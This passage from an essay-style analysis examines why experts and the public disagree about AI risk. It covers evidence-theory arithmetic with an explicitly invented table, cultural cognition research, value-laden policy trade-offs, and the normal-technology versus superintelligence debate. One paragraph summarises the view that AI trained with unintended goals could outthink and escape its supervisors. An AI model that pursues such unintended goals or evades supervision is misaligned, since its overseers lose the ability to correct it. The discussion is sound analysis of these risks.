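You know that one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*. You also know that two sides are blank, which leaves four that could have a star, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the *probability* is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility represents what you don't know, and it disappears once you have seen every side.

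The same arithmetic applies to catastrophe. An expert divides 100 per cent among evidence for it, evidence against it and ignorance. Plausibility is the share for evidence in favour plus the share for ignorance. Probability is the share for evidence in favour divided by the combined shares for evidence in favour and against. In the institute's structured debate, the probabilities given by the sceptics and the concerned group differed 250-fold. Lohn uses this arithmetic to show that the two groups could in theory have had exactly the same belief.

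| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Catastrophe, sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Catastrophe, concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

If these invented figures were right, the two sides would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. More arguments for concern wouldn't address that disagreement, so they would do better to discuss the sceptics' reasons for confidence. Lohn doubts that the real groups had equal beliefs, because each gave its own positive reasons. But nobody asked them for anything except a probability, so we can't know. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that something will happen and how strong the evidence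 is that it won't.

Asking the two extra questions would take little effort, but it is less clear how to use the answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined belief is 32 per cent, because each adds evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined belief is only 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the rule used. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, and that experts have had more practice at judging probabilities. The table also shows how fragile a probability can be. The concerned expert's 25 per cent is based on 0.2 per cent of the evidence they would need, and assumes that the rest would divide in the same way.

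### Values behind causal beliefs

Kahan is best known for research on cultural cognition, people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. The theory sorts people by whether they favour hierarchy or equality, and whether they put the individual or the community first. Someone who admires private enterprise may resist the claim that industry is heating the planet, because it would justify restrictions on business and accepting it might set them against their friends. They would sincerely describe their resistance as a judgment about the climate.

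In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman described a fictional scientist with impressive qualifications to Americans, and randomly varied whether he thought climate change was a serious danger. People were much more likely to accept him as an expert when his conclusion fitted their group's values. If that happens with AI, Ruth and Tom could both decide to follow the experts and still disagree, because they would count different people as experts.

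In the podcast study, opponents' arguments about existential risk were mostly about causes and forecasts and seldom about values. This doesn't count against cultural cognition, which predicts the same result. If values affect what people believe about causes, their arguments will be about causes, and someone who classifies the arguments will rarely see the values behind them.

A match between people's beliefs about AI and their politics or profession would be a stronger sign that values are involved, but the evidence for one is mixed. Democratic and Republican local officials expected similar effects from AI, and the four professions on the institute's panel gave similar forecasts. However, state legislators split along party lines over AI in policing and weapons, subjects on which the parties already disagreed. In the structured debate, most sceptics said they would ignore a change of mind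 among leading alignment researchers, which resembles how people reacted to the invented scientist. That could be cultural cognition or a reasonable judgment about who forecasts well.

Nanotechnology is another useful comparison, because most people knew little about it when Kahan and colleagues studied public views of it. Their *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) found that Americans with different values had similar views of the technology until they read balanced information about it, and then they divided. After the release of ChatGPT, the gap between the parties on regulating AI narrowed instead among American officials, though they might still divide over the details.

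Cultural cognition is about how values distort beliefs, but values also matter when nobody's beliefs are distorted. Imagine two ministers who agree that AI has a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction. They also agree that a law to slow its development would reduce this to 2 per cent, but would cause 100 million deaths by delaying new medicines. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk by 1 percentage point would save 80 million of them on average. A minister who counts only people alive today would expect the law to cause more deaths than it prevents, and would vote against it. One who also counts the generations who would never be born after an extinction would vote for it.

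The two ministers' causal maps are identical, and no discovery about AI would settle their disagreement. A researcher could add a point called "a good outcome" to each map, with arrows from new medicines and from human survival. But the strength of those arrows would reflect what each minister cares about, so evidence about AI could not show that either was mistaken.

The highest risk a person would accept is also a value judgment, and the national security survey rightly included a separate question about it. But a single limit doesn't specify who bears the risk. Someone might accept a 1 per cent risk to themselves in return for a cure, but object to a company imposing the same risk on people who would never receive it. Most of O'Donovan's respondents worried that AI's harms and benefits would be unevenly spread, and a limit on total risk doesn't capture that concern.

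### Normal technology or superintelligence?

People may disagree about AI because they see the whole subject differently, which any list of separate beliefs would miss. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which contrasts their worldview with one that expects superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from turning them into products, which is slower, and from people and organisations learning to use them, which is slower still. They expect this to take decades. They also expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend more and more of their work supervising it. They want governments to make society better at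 withstanding accidents and misuse, and warn that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile.

Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani restated the position in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones.

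People who expect superintelligence, such as Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors, think electricity is a poor comparison because once AI can do AI research, each system can help build the next one faster. This could happen inside a single company, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would do little to delay it. They think such systems could outperform the best humans at every kind of mental work, and that training might give them goals nobody intended. In their view, supervision won't be enough to control a system that can outthink its supervisors, so its makers have to get its goals right first. They also think governments shouldn't set a risk aside because it is speculative, since by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

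Surveys can't easily show which of these worldviews a person holds. Few researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and O'Donovan and colleagues infer from this that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology. But a person's greatest worry doesn't reliably show what they expect AI to become.

Parts of the dispute can be turned into cruxes. Researchers can measure how quickly organisations adopt AI and test whether its progress on verifiable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. They can also see whether AI research accelerates when it is automated or slows down at the next bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power. The 2026 restatement makes cruxes easier to find because it accepts rapid progress, which narrows the disagreement to what that progress will lead to.

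But a worldview also includes standards of evidence, and these are harder to turn into a question with a date. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on the history of earlier technologies and give little weight to probability forecasts. Their opponents rely more on trends in AI and on theoretical arguments about what a very capable system would do. Similarly, in the structured debate, the concerned group was more willing than the sceptics to trust arguments with many steps. Lohn suggests that the two groups may have treated ignorance differently. People with different standards can also draw opposite lessons from the same event. When AI solves a famous mathematical problem, one side can see evidence of general reasoning, while the other can point out that a computer could check the answer.

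A series of results could still change someone's worldview even if no single result would. Take a sceptic who thinks the normal-technology view is 100 times as likely to be right as the superintelligence view. She accepts that certain results would each be three times as likely if the superintelligence view were right. Each such result should divide her odds by three, so after four the odds still slightly favour normal technology, and after five they favour superintelligence by more than two to one. This works only if the results are independent, and several benchmark records that come from one advance are not. She would also need to write down what her view predicts before each result arrives, or she could explain all five away.
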